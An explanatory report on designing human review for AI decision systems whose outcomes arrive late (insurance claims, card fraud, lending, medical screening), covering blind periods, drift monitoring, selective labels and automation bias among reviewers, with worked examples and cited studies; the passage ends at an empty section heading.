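# Human review in AI products where outcomes arrive late: healthcare, finance and manufacturing

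## Slow feedback and the places where a person can review

Human review of AI means that a person can check, correct or stop what an AI system produces. How that review has to work depends a good deal on how soon people learn whether a decision was right. An online shop that recommends a product finds out within seconds, because the customer clicks or doesn't. A clinic that misreads a mammogram as normal may not learn of the mistake until a cancer appears, which can take up to two years in a programme that invites women every two years. Meanwhile, the AI system keeps reading mammograms, and nobody can tell from the results whether it reads them well.

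In healthcare, finance and manufacturing, it often takes a long time to learn whether a decision was right. An *outcome label* is the later fact that shows this, such as a default, a diagnosis or a part failure. *Feedback delay* is the time between a decision and its outcome label. A *blind period* is the stretch in which a system keeps making decisions whose labels have not yet arrived. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) treats the blind period as a permanent feature of fraud detection, credit scoring and clinical risk assessment. Regulated firms add further delay because they validate software before they deploy it. Solozobov estimates that six months or more can pass between spotting a possible problem and confirming it from outcomes.

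Some labels never arrive. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a comparison of fraud-detection models, distinguishes labels that arrive immediately, labels that arrive after a finite delay, and labels whose delay has no limit. A label can also be missing because of the decision itself. If a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. This is *selective feedback*, where the system's decisions determine which outcomes appear. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, give credit underwriting and medical screening as examples. They warn that evaluating only the verified cases can produce biased results, as when a lender studies only the loans it made and so misses the applicants it wrongly refused.

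### How long the wait is

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements from a working fraud detection system. Only 1% of compromised cards were removed from the network within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most took a week to ten days. Investigators are few and a low-risk alert can wait for days, so staffing decisions cause part of the feedback delay.

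Fraud that no alert catches is found only when the cardholder reports it. According to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020), a chargeback request (the cardholder's demand for the money back) generally comes nearly a month after the transaction. Some cardholders never notice the fraud, and others file chargebacks for reasons unrelated to fraud, so fraud labels may be missing or wrong. The payment company Adyen says cardholders generally have up to 120 days to file a chargeback, and up to 540 days in some Visa and Mastercard cases, such as pre-orders and travel.

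| Decision | Outcome label | Feedback delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment with an alert | Investigator confirms fraud | Mostly within 7 to 10 days | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Card payment without an alert | Cardholder disputes it | Nearly a month; limit of 120 days, sometimes 540 | *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods*; Adyen |
| Loan | Default | Days to months, a range given for fraud, credit and clinical risk together | Solozobov |
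| Insurance claim | Later evidence on the claim | Months to years | Solozobov |
| Clinical prediction, including screening | Diagnosis | Months to years | Solozobov |
| Manufactured part | Failure in the field | Any point in the part's service life, or never | Follows from the label itself |

The lower rows are much less well supported than the upper ones. Solozobov reports no measurements for insurance or clinical prediction, and the low end of the range for loans is plainly too short, since a borrower has to miss payments before defaulting.

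### Five positions for a reviewer

Suppose an insurer receives a thousand claims a day and uses a model to recommend whether to pay or refuse each one. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, it may find out months later, when the claimant wins an appeal, or never, if the claimant gives up. Nobody complains about a claim that was wrongly paid. A claims adjuster could step in at several points.

A person can review a case before seeing the AI's output. The adjuster reads the file and writes down a decision, and the insurer then compares it with the model's. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) lists combining separate judgements in this way as one of three basic workflows, along with giving a person AI assistance and delegating each case to either a person or a machine. Its example comes from astronomy, where researchers combined volunteers' classifications with those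 of an image model to identify supernovae. This is the most expensive arrangement for the insurer, because a person does the full work on every case. It is also the only one in which the model's answer cannot influence the person's decision.

More commonly, the adjuster sees the recommendation and has to approve it before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this arrangement a gate, meaning that no decision is issued without the person's contribution. They contrast it with a switch, where the decision goes out by default unless someone stops it. They argue that the person's role differs in kind between the two, although a well-known scale of automation puts them on neighbouring steps, as if a veto window were only slightly more automated than an approval requirement. The claims queue supports their argument, because when the adjuster is ill, refusals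 wait for approval under a gate but all go out under a switch.

Approval and veto both leave time to prevent harm. For this reason, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, treats oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls this stage the critical window, in which an operator can still act before the output takes effect. Some products have no such window. A card payment leaves about a hundred milliseconds for a fraud check, as Nguyen and colleagues note, so investigators step in after the payment and block the card, which prevents further fraud but not the first fraudulent payment.

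The usual fallback is to review decisions afterwards. For example, an adjuster might reread the files for a sample of last week's refusals. In Baum and Laux's account, this kind of review changes the system's future behaviour but not the individual decision. An insurer can reopen a refusal it finds to be wrong, but by then the patient may have gone without the treatment. A review counts as before the fact if it happens before the refusal letters go out, as when the insurer holds them overnight and an adjuster checks the batch in the morning.

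A person can also monitor the whole system, for example by tracking refusal rates by hospital or model version, with the power to retrain the model or switch it off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this systemic oversight and distinguishes it from real-time oversight of single outputs and from compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. A systemic overseer can notice patterns that no single claim file would show, but while most outcomes are still unknown, the dashboard shows mostly inputs and scores.

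The last place where a person can review is on appeal. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists examining an output after someone contests it as one of many forms of human involvement. She points out that the EU's AI Act uses "human oversight" only for those that take place while the system is in use. A successful appeal gives the insurer one of the better outcome labels it will get, but these labels come only from claimants who had the energy to appeal, so this feedback is also selective.

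The same adjuster can hold more than one of these positions. But a person who must sign every claim for the queue to move is part of the process, and Baum and Laux doubt that such a person keeps the distance needed to oversee it. Where nobody else can do the job, they suggest adding an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level.

### What makes oversight effective

Gaube and colleagues give the Dagstuhl group's working definition of human oversight, which is deliberate work to bring the risks of using an AI system for a particular job down to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. They often work within an organisation that divides the task among several roles. Oversight is effective if it leads to a "reduced likelihood of occurrence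 and severity of harms" from the system's operation.

That reduction can happen in three ways, each harder than the last. The easiest is for a person to take over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. It is harder to detect errors in output that looks normal, and harder still for the person and the system together to outperform either one alone.

Langer and colleagues add that effective review depends on four things: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. In the claims queue, the adjuster would need epistemic access to the medical record as well as the score, and the causal power to pay a claim the model rejected. Self-control would mean staying attentive through a long run of correct recommendations. A bonus for closing claims quickly would work against fitting intentions.

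The definition measures oversight by harm avoided, but nobody can count harm yet during a blind period. The insurer therefore needs other evidence that its adjusters catch mistakes. For instance, it can deliberately place claims in the queue with answers it knows are wrong and check whether the adjusters catch them.

### The same queue, designed and skipped

*Skipped oversight* is review that is absent, or that exists on paper but cannot change the result. Suppose the insurer finishes its model and adds an "approve" button two weeks before launch. Three adjusters share the thousand daily claims, so in an eight-hour day they have about 86 seconds for each one. The screen shows the model's score and a reason code. To overrule the model, an adjuster must write a justification, and the time this takes counts against a target. The insurer can still truthfully say that a person approved every claim.

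EDPS calls this sort of involvement a "symbolic gesture". It reasons that if operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias), the decision is in effect automated. Gaube and colleagues see a further danger, the illusion of human control, when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. The adjusters in this example would probably take the blame for missing a bad refusal, though they had only 90 seconds to spot it.

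In *designed oversight*, the product team builds human review into the workflow by deciding which cases people review, what evidence they see, how much time and authority they have, and how the team will test the review. The insurer might let the model pay clear claims alone and hold every proposed refusal for two days until an adjuster has decided it. If the model proposes a hundred refusals a day, the same three adjusters have more than 14 minutes for each. They see the full record and can pay a claim on their own authority. A person also fully checks a small random sample of the claims the model would have settled alone, since otherwise nobody would look at the wrongful payments. These checks require additional staff time.

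EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists many of the safeguards that human review needs, including a maximum workload for each shift, a record of every override, accessible appeals, and authority for operators to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. EDPS wrote it as a self-assessment tool and offers no data on whether organisations that meet more of its items make better decisions. EDPS also says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in production until its makers have fixed it.

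### Choices that are costly to add after launch

BCG, the consulting firm, argues that companies should plan oversight when they first conceive a product, and that adding it just before deployment is too late. The advice comes from consulting work on generative AI, not from a study. Timing is a simpler reason to plan at least four things early: a pause before a decision takes effect, a record of the information the system had, enough reviewers, and cases kept for comparison.

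A pause for review is easy to add while the workflow is still being designed. Once an insurer has promised hospitals instant answers and they have arranged admissions around that promise, adding a two-day hold on refusals means renegotiating with every hospital.

The record matters because a claim's file and the model can both change before the outcome is known. Suppose an appeal succeeds nine months after the refusal. By then the file contains letters and test results that came in later, and the insurer may have replaced the model twice. Unless the insurer saved the inputs, the model version and the output on the day of the refusal, nobody can establish whether the model misread the evidence, which calls for a better model, or never had it, which calls for a better intake form.

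If reading a claim properly takes ten minutes, reading all thousand takes about 21 adjusters, but the insurer in the skipped version budgeted for three. BCG recommends including review time in the business case from the start, so that a company learns early if that time would cancel out the savings. It also recommends reviewers with relevant experience. For claims, that means skilled adjusters, and an insurer that has let its adjusters go can't rehire them quickly.

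Cases kept for comparison are the least obvious of the four. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) studies systems that approve or block each suspicious event or send it to an analyst. Deng argues that before a firm lets the model act alone, it needs recent audits of randomly chosen cases as well as a confident score. The audits must include cases that the firm would otherwise have automated. Each audit takes an analyst's time now but provides evidence only after the feedback delay. An insurer that starts random checks a year after launch must therefore wait another full delay before it learns anything from them.

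Even then, the audits cover only past decisions. Deng proves that, unless a firm assumes something about how past error rates carry over to the present, everything it can observe today is consistent both with all its pending automated decisions being right and with all of them being wrong. Recent audits make that assumption easier to defend because it has to hold for a shorter period.

Some of these choices are harder to fix later than others. An insurer can pay to add a pause or more adjusters later, but it can't reconstruct what information was available to the model about last year's claims, or what a random check of those claims would have found at the time.

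## How errors build up before outcomes arrive

If a model gets worse during a blind period, it goes on deciding cases at the usual pace. The harm therefore depends heavily on how long the change goes unnoticed:

extra wrong decisions = decisions per day × rise in error rate × days until someone detects the rise

Suppose an insurer half the size of the one above uses a model that decides 500 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong. The insurer accepted those 10 wrong decisions a day when it launched the model. If the error rate jumps to 5% and outcome labels take a year to arrive, the insurer makes 500 × 0.03 × 365 = 5,475 extra wrong decisions before it learns the outcome of any claim decided after the jump.

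Once labels arrive, the insurer needs very few of them to detect the problem. The first day's batch contains about 25 errors instead of the usual 10, well outside ordinary variation. A better statistical test on the outcomes would save a few days at most, because nearly all the harm builds up while the insurer waits for labels. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a framework for responding to drift, describes this as two clocks. Measures that need labels trail the present by the length of the label delay, while measures computed from inputs alone are current.

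If the error rate climbed steadily from 2% to 5% over the year instead of jumping suddenly, there would be about half as many extra errors that year. But the first outcomes to arrive would show almost no change, so the insurer would need to wait well beyond the year to see the increase.

### Re-reviewing twenty cases a day

The insurer can shorten the wait with *random re-review*, a full human check of cases drawn at random, including those the AI system was sure of. Suppose adjusters re-review 20 of the 500 claims each day. At ten minutes a claim, this takes one person three hours and twenty minutes. Suppose also that they correct 80% of the AI system's wrong outputs (their *catch rate*) and never mark a correct decision as wrong.

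In 30 days, adjusters check 600 claims. At the old error rate of 2%, 12 of these would be wrong and the adjusters would find 9.6 on average. At the new rate of 5%, 30 are wrong and they find about 24. By then the model has made 500 × 0.03 × 30 = 450 extra wrong decisions, instead of the 5,475 it would make in a year.

Chance alone is unlikely to produce a count of 24, because a monthly count that averages 9.6 usually stays within about three of that average. If the insurer investigates whenever a month's count reaches 17, it will investigate needlessly in about 2% of normal months and have about a 95% chance of noticing the jump after one month.

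The calculation works only if the sample is random, the adjusters finish their checks promptly, and the insurer knows what count is normal. Errors also must not arrive in clusters, as they would if one hospital sent a hundred similar claims on the same day. The assumption most likely to fail is that the adjusters catch the new errors as often as the old ones.

A smaller rise takes longer to detect. If the error rate goes from 2% to only 3%, the adjusters find 14.4 errors a month on average instead of 9.6, and the count reaches 17 in only about 28% of months. The insurer has to pool around 200 days of checks to detect this rise as reliably as the larger one.

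| Error rate rises from 2% to | Claims re-reviewed a day | Days until the rise shows | Extra wrong decisions by then | Extra wrong decisions if the insurer waits a year for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 30 | 450 | 5,475 |
| 3% | 20 | about 200 | about 1,000 | 1,825 |
| 3% | 40 | about 100 | about 500 | 1,825 |

A small rise in the failure rate can do more harm than a large one before anyone notices it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulated 2,000 streams of 2,000 tasks, with the failure rate jumping halfway through each stream. When the rate went from 2% to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after 55 tasks on average. When it went from 2% to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of streams, after 490 tasks on average.

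An overall count can also miss a group of cases that the model handles badly. In another simulation in the same paper, one subgroup made up 5% of cases and failed at three times the permitted rate. The system as a whole still passed an audit of 400 random cases 63% of the time. It almost always passed an audit of 1,600, because the larger sample measured the average more precisely and the average was acceptable. To guarantee the subgroup's error rate, reviewers would have to audit 6,240 random cases, which would take 312 days at 20 a day. An insurer worried about a particular group, such as patients with a rare disease, would do better to draw a separate sample from it.

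Finally, the more often the insurer checks the count, the more false alarms it will get. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compared ways of testing a model's accuracy repeatedly. One that didn't correct for the repetition raised false alarms far more often than the intended 5% of the time. If the insurer checks a rolling 30-day count every morning, it needs a threshold higher than 17.

### Kinds of drift

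Error rates often rise because of *drift*, a change over time in the cases a model receives, or in how those cases relate to outcomes. Write X for everything the model sees about a claim and Y for the right answer, pay or refuse. Researchers distinguish three kinds:

- Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of cases. For example, the insurer signs up a mining company and starts to receive more claims for lung disease.
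- Label shift is a change in P(Y), the share of cases with each right answer. For example, the police close several fraudulent clinics, and fewer claims deserve refusal.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the right answer for a given case. For example, a trial shows that a treatment works and the medical guideline changes, so a file that called for refusal in May calls for payment in June.

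Label shift can make a model look better or worse even when its ability to tell good claims from bad hasn't changed. Suppose the model flags 90% of the claims that deserve refusal and 5% of those that don't. If 5% of all claims deserve refusal, about 49% of its flags are right. If 20% deserve refusal, about 82% are right. Prati and de Faria recommend monitoring how often the model is right among claims that deserve refusal and, separately, among those that don't, because neither rate depends on the size of its group.

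Concept drift is the most troublesome kind of drift during a blind period. In the guideline example, the same sort of files arrive in June as in May, and the model gives them the same scores. A dashboard of inputs, scores and recommendations therefore looks the same as if the guideline had never changed, and no alarm rule that uses only this information can detect the change.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knows everything about the old cases, their outcomes and the new inputs can work out an arbitrary model's current accuracy only if their assumptions about the drift exactly determine P(Y | X), the probability of each right answer given the input. It is enough to assume either that the right answer for a given case hasn't changed, or that only the shares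 of right answers have changed, while claims of each type look the same as before. But these two assumptions can give different accuracy figures for the same data, and there is no way to tell from the data which figure is right.

In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) pooled a model's estimates of its own error on each image in a standard set to detect when the model was failing. When the images were degraded, the pooled signal ranked a failing batch above a sound one about 95% of the time. When the images stayed the same and only the correct labels changed, it did so exactly 50% of the time, no better than chance.

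Concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs. After the guideline changes, doctors may prescribe the treatment more often, so the insurer would see more claims for it. An input monitor could then rightly raise an alarm, but it also raises many alarms over changes that don't matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply chain models in which every statistical test for input drift gave a highly significant result, but none of the changes mattered to operations.

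### Two simulations of drift in a blind period

Solozobov, an independent researcher, tested monitors of this kind on the IEEE-CIS fraud data, a public set of 590,540 online card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then altered the next five 30-day windows in three ways and checked whether a combined score from the monitors departed from its usual value. The table also gives the model's F1 in the last window. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds found with the share of fraud alarms that are right.

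| Change to the data | Windows in which the monitors reacted | Model's F1 in the last window (0.142 with no change) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to three input fields | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise added and some labels reversed | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The zero was certain in advance, even though the relabelling severely damaged the model's performance, because the monitors used only data that Solozobov had left unchanged. The relabelling also lowered the fraud rate, so it mixes concept drift with label shift. The first window with added noise is more informative. The monitors raised an alarm there, although the model's F1 was 0.179, almost the same as the 0.178 it scored without the noise.

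Solozobov also simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the available evidence supported decisions about the model. By day 60 the score had fallen to 0.42 without drift and to 0.24 with the relabelled frauds. These figures depend on Solozobov's assumption about how quickly old evidence loses its value, so another bank could not use them as deadlines. The study covers one dataset and a very weak model, with an F1 of 0.133 at the start.

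Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, studied what happens when labels arrive late. They built a simulation from a survey about mental health in technology companies and used it to test a model that predicts who has sought treatment. Over 20 steps, they gradually halved the strength of the link between reporting that a condition interferes with work and seeking treatment. The model's precision, meaning the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors that tracked only the inputs gave no reliable alarm.

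The researchers also tried a detector that used outcomes and fired when precision dropped by more than five percentage points. It first fired at step 6 with instant labels and at step 10 with labels a week late. With labels a month or a year late, it never fired.

"Never" here means within the simulated period, which lasted only about 33 days. A detector with a one-month delay therefore received labels only for roughly the first three days, before precision had fallen. It would presumably have fired in a longer run. The simulation illustrates how late labels delay detection, but it doesn't show that outcome-based detection fails in general.

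### Estimating performance from the model's own confidence

Many models give a probability with each answer, which monitoring software can use to estimate how often the model is wrong. This requires the probabilities to be *calibrated*, meaning that answers given a probability of 90% are correct about 90% of the time. Adding up each answer's probability of being wrong then gives the expected number of errors.

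*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes the calculation used in NannyML, an open-source monitoring library. Suppose the model gives four claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 of deserving refusal, and refuses those above 0.5. The two refusals have chances of 0.1 and 0.2 of being wrong, which gives 0.3 expected wrong refusals. The two payments have chances of 0.3 and 0.1 of being wrong, which gives 0.4 expected wrong payments. The insurer can add these to get 0.7 expected errors in the four decisions before any outcomes arrive.

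Garg and colleagues propose a variation that uses old cases with known outcomes to set a confidence threshold. They choose the threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate for the new cases. In their tests, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those from earlier methods.

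The weakness is that the calibration has to be established on old cases. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) notes that many modern models are poorly calibrated to begin with. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that P(Y | X) stays the same. Concept drift violates this assumption. If a new guideline raises the insurer's error rate from 2% to 5%, the model's confidence doesn't change, so the estimate stays at 2%.

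Estimates of a model's error rate made before outcomes arrive tend to be too low. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that confidence-based methods tended to understate the true error rate when conditions changed. The finding comes from radar, but Solozobov expects the same bias in fraud detection. Prati and de Faria use calibrated probabilities in place of labels that haven't arrived. In some real datasets, their correction recovered recall, the share of positive cases found, but it only partly corrected other measures, including precision.

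As another stand-in for performance, a company can track how often its model disagrees with a second one, although Solozobov points out that the two will still agree if drift affects both in the same way. A rise in complaints or in the *override rate*, the share of all AI outputs that reviewers change, may also mean that performance has dropped, but a new policy or new staff could cause the same rise.

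Early outcomes are more promising because they carry some information about Y. In Sanderink's simulations of a model that ranks shares, a signal built from returns partway through the forecast period ranked bad periods above good ones about 80% of the time. Signals built only from the model's scores did so about 55% of the time. The simulations used historical data on at most 100 US shares. Early outcomes can also mislead. For example, the frauds that customers report first are probably the obvious ones.

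There is little evidence about how well methods for monitoring and auditing AI products work in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of these methods and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic use.

### Outcomes that never arrive

Waiting eventually solves delay, but not selective feedback. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses selective feedback as Y = Z × Y*. For a lender, Y* is 1 if the applicant would default and 0 if they would repay. Z is 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if it refuses. Y is the outcome the lender records. Y is always 0 for a refused applicant, so unless the lender also records Z, a refused applicant looks the same in its records as one who repaid.

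Suppose 1,000 people apply:

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Refused | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The lender sees the whole top row but only the total of the bottom row. It knows of 40 bad decisions among 800 loans, or 5%. It actually made 180 bad decisions among 1,000 applicants, or 18%, because it also refused 140 people who would have repaid. From its own records, it can tell only that between 0 and 200 of the refusals were wrong, so its true error rate is between 4% and 24%.

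*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses one notation for both delay and selective feedback. Each case has a time at which its label becomes available, set to infinity if the label never arrives. At any moment, people can learn only from the cases whose time has passed. The label for a loan approved today might arrive in a year. A refused loan never gets a label, so waiting will not narrow the range from 4% to 24%.

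In all three industries, it is common for a decision to prevent the outcome from being observed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of this problem in diagnostic testing, diagnosis, loan repayment and financial auditing. If a doctor doesn't order a test, for example, the patient has no test result. In manufacturing, when an inspector scraps a part, no one finds out whether it would have failed in the field.

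An obvious remedy, giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones, works badly if loan officers relied on something they didn't record. Two applicants may look identical in the data, but one got the loan because they had a convincing explanation for a missed payment. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers relied on. For example, if a lender has never approved anyone with a certain kind of income, it has no similar approved applicants to give more weight to.

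*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers. A lenient loan officer approves some applicants whom a strict one would refuse, and their repayments give some evidence of how the strict officer's refused applicants would have repaid. This helps only if the two officers see comparable applicants, and it gives no information about people whom every officer refuses.

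Selective feedback can also conceal drift. If a large employer reopens and the refused applicants become good borrowers, the top row of the table doesn't change. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes the same effect in software companies that use automated tests to decide which product changes to release. Changes released on test scores alone produce no measured outcomes, so the company can't tell when the scores stop predicting real results. The paper's remedy is to test a random fraction of those changes in a live experiment anyway. A lender can similarly approve a few applicants it would otherwise have refused, at some cost.

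### When a reviewer's judgement can stand in for the outcome

Random re-review covers cases that have no outcome data, since an adjuster can read a refused claim as easily as a paid one. But the adjuster's verdict is only a substitute for the outcome label, so re-review arguably just replaces the model's output with a person's opinion.

The objection is weak when a reviewer can find the answer in the file or by making a phone call. A careful adjuster can establish today whether a policy covers a treatment or whether an invoice matches the operation. The objection is much stronger when the decision depends on a forecast. A loan officer can see that the model misread an applicant's income, but not whether the applicant will lose their job next spring. Re-reviewing such decisions detects mishandled evidence but does little to show whether the forecasts are right.

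De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts decide consistently to fill in for outcomes nobody can see. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested such an approach in simulations that assumed selective feedback, as with child maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is visible only if a worker follows up the call. Combining expert decisions with known outcomes worked best in every case except what the paper calls the method's failure mode. Agreement among experts is useful evidence as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

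The same condition applies to a reviewer and a model. In the insurer's 600 re-reviewed claims, the rise in the error rate from 2% to 5% adds 18 wrong decisions. If the adjusters catch 80% of these 18, the monthly count of caught errors rises from 9.6 to 24. If they catch only 40%, it rises to 16.8, just short of the threshold of 17. If they catch none, it stays at 9.6, and the insurer sees a normal count every month while the extra errors build up towards 5,475.

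The model and the adjusters can have the same blind spots. A model trained on the adjusters' past decisions will have learned their mistakes. A good forgery may fool both. If the guideline changed last week and nobody has told the adjusters, they will approve the model's outdated refusals. Rereading the same file doesn't help in these cases, because the insurer needs information from outside it. For a few of the re-reviewed claims, it could ask the hospital for the original records or have a specialist who follows current research decide the case afresh.

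The insurer can also test the adjusters with *seeded errors* (planted wrong answers), but these cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of. It should therefore keep every re-review verdict and compare it with the outcome label if one arrives. The comparison comes a year too late for those claims, but it may be the only way to discover a kind of error that neither the adjusters nor the model could detect.

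## Why an approval step added at the end misses errors

The case for the insurer's random re-review relied on the assumption that its adjusters caught 80% of the model's errors. That rate is optimistic for a product whose team built the model first and added an approval step at the end. In experiments where people receive wrong advice from a machine, they typically still reach the right answer between a fifth and two-thirds of the time.

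### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, and concern about it is much older than today's AI products. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job leaves a person to watch a machine that rarely fails and to take over when it does, using skills that have faded from lack of practice. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi similarly argue that long use of AI agents wears down the abilities that overseers need.

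Automation bias can lead a reviewer to overlook something because the machine didn't flag it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested this in *Automation bias in action* (2026) with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in 28 of them. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on these images when using the AI.

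When the AI wrongly marked a healthy breast, the same readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, compared with 21% when they read those cases without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false prompts anyway. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only ten readers, and they always read the cases without AI first.

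False alarms can mislead reviewers too, especially inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated brain scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on the same scans, they gave that rating in 7 of 30. Very experienced readers gave it 19 times both with and without the false mark.

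Experience gave only partial protection against wrong suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated about 20% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced readers about 46%.

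*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors diagnosed less accurately when given faulty AI recommendations, despite their training. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

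If the three altered cases account for the whole gap, the second group got about 62% of those cases right. Some of those correct answers may have come from physicians who never read the bad advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Reviewers don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one. But final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%, against 85.0% when a human did), because the AI raised more false alarms.

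*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in real clinics and found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessments and those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show how often they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

### Errors too rare to look for

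Researchers need plenty of AI errors to measure how people respond to them. The AI was wrong in 47% of the NHS readers' cases and in 30% of the later cases in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. A working product may be wrong in 2% of cases or fewer. At 2%, an adjuster who reviews 33 proposed refusals a day would see a wrong one about every day and a half. If the model improved to a 0.2% error rate, the adjuster would see one about every three working weeks.

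Reviewers may judge cases differently when errors are rare. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that a higher share of cancers in a reading list may unconsciously change how readily radiologists flag abnormalities. Similarly, an adjuster who expects nearly every refusal to be right may want unusually strong evidence before overturning one. Experiments in which AI errors are common may therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch in real products.

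Motivating people to oversee AI may also cost more as the AI becomes more reliable, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue in research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. If a careful check takes ten minutes and one claim in 50 has an error, an adjuster does more than eight hours of checking for each error in the queue. If one in 500 has an error, it takes about 83 hours. A bonus for each error caught would then have to be ten times larger to make the same effort worthwhile.

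In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) discusses an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick, who writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

Delayed feedback makes the problem worse. An adjuster who approves a wrong refusal today may never hear that the appeal succeeded nine months later. Each approval seems to have gone well, so the adjuster has little reason to trust the model less when it gets worse.

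People can miss even a large drop in an AI's reliability. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with AI help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. The trial tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training, but it still gives an insurer good reason not to rely on its adjusters to notice when an AI becomes less reliable.

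### Volume and time pressure

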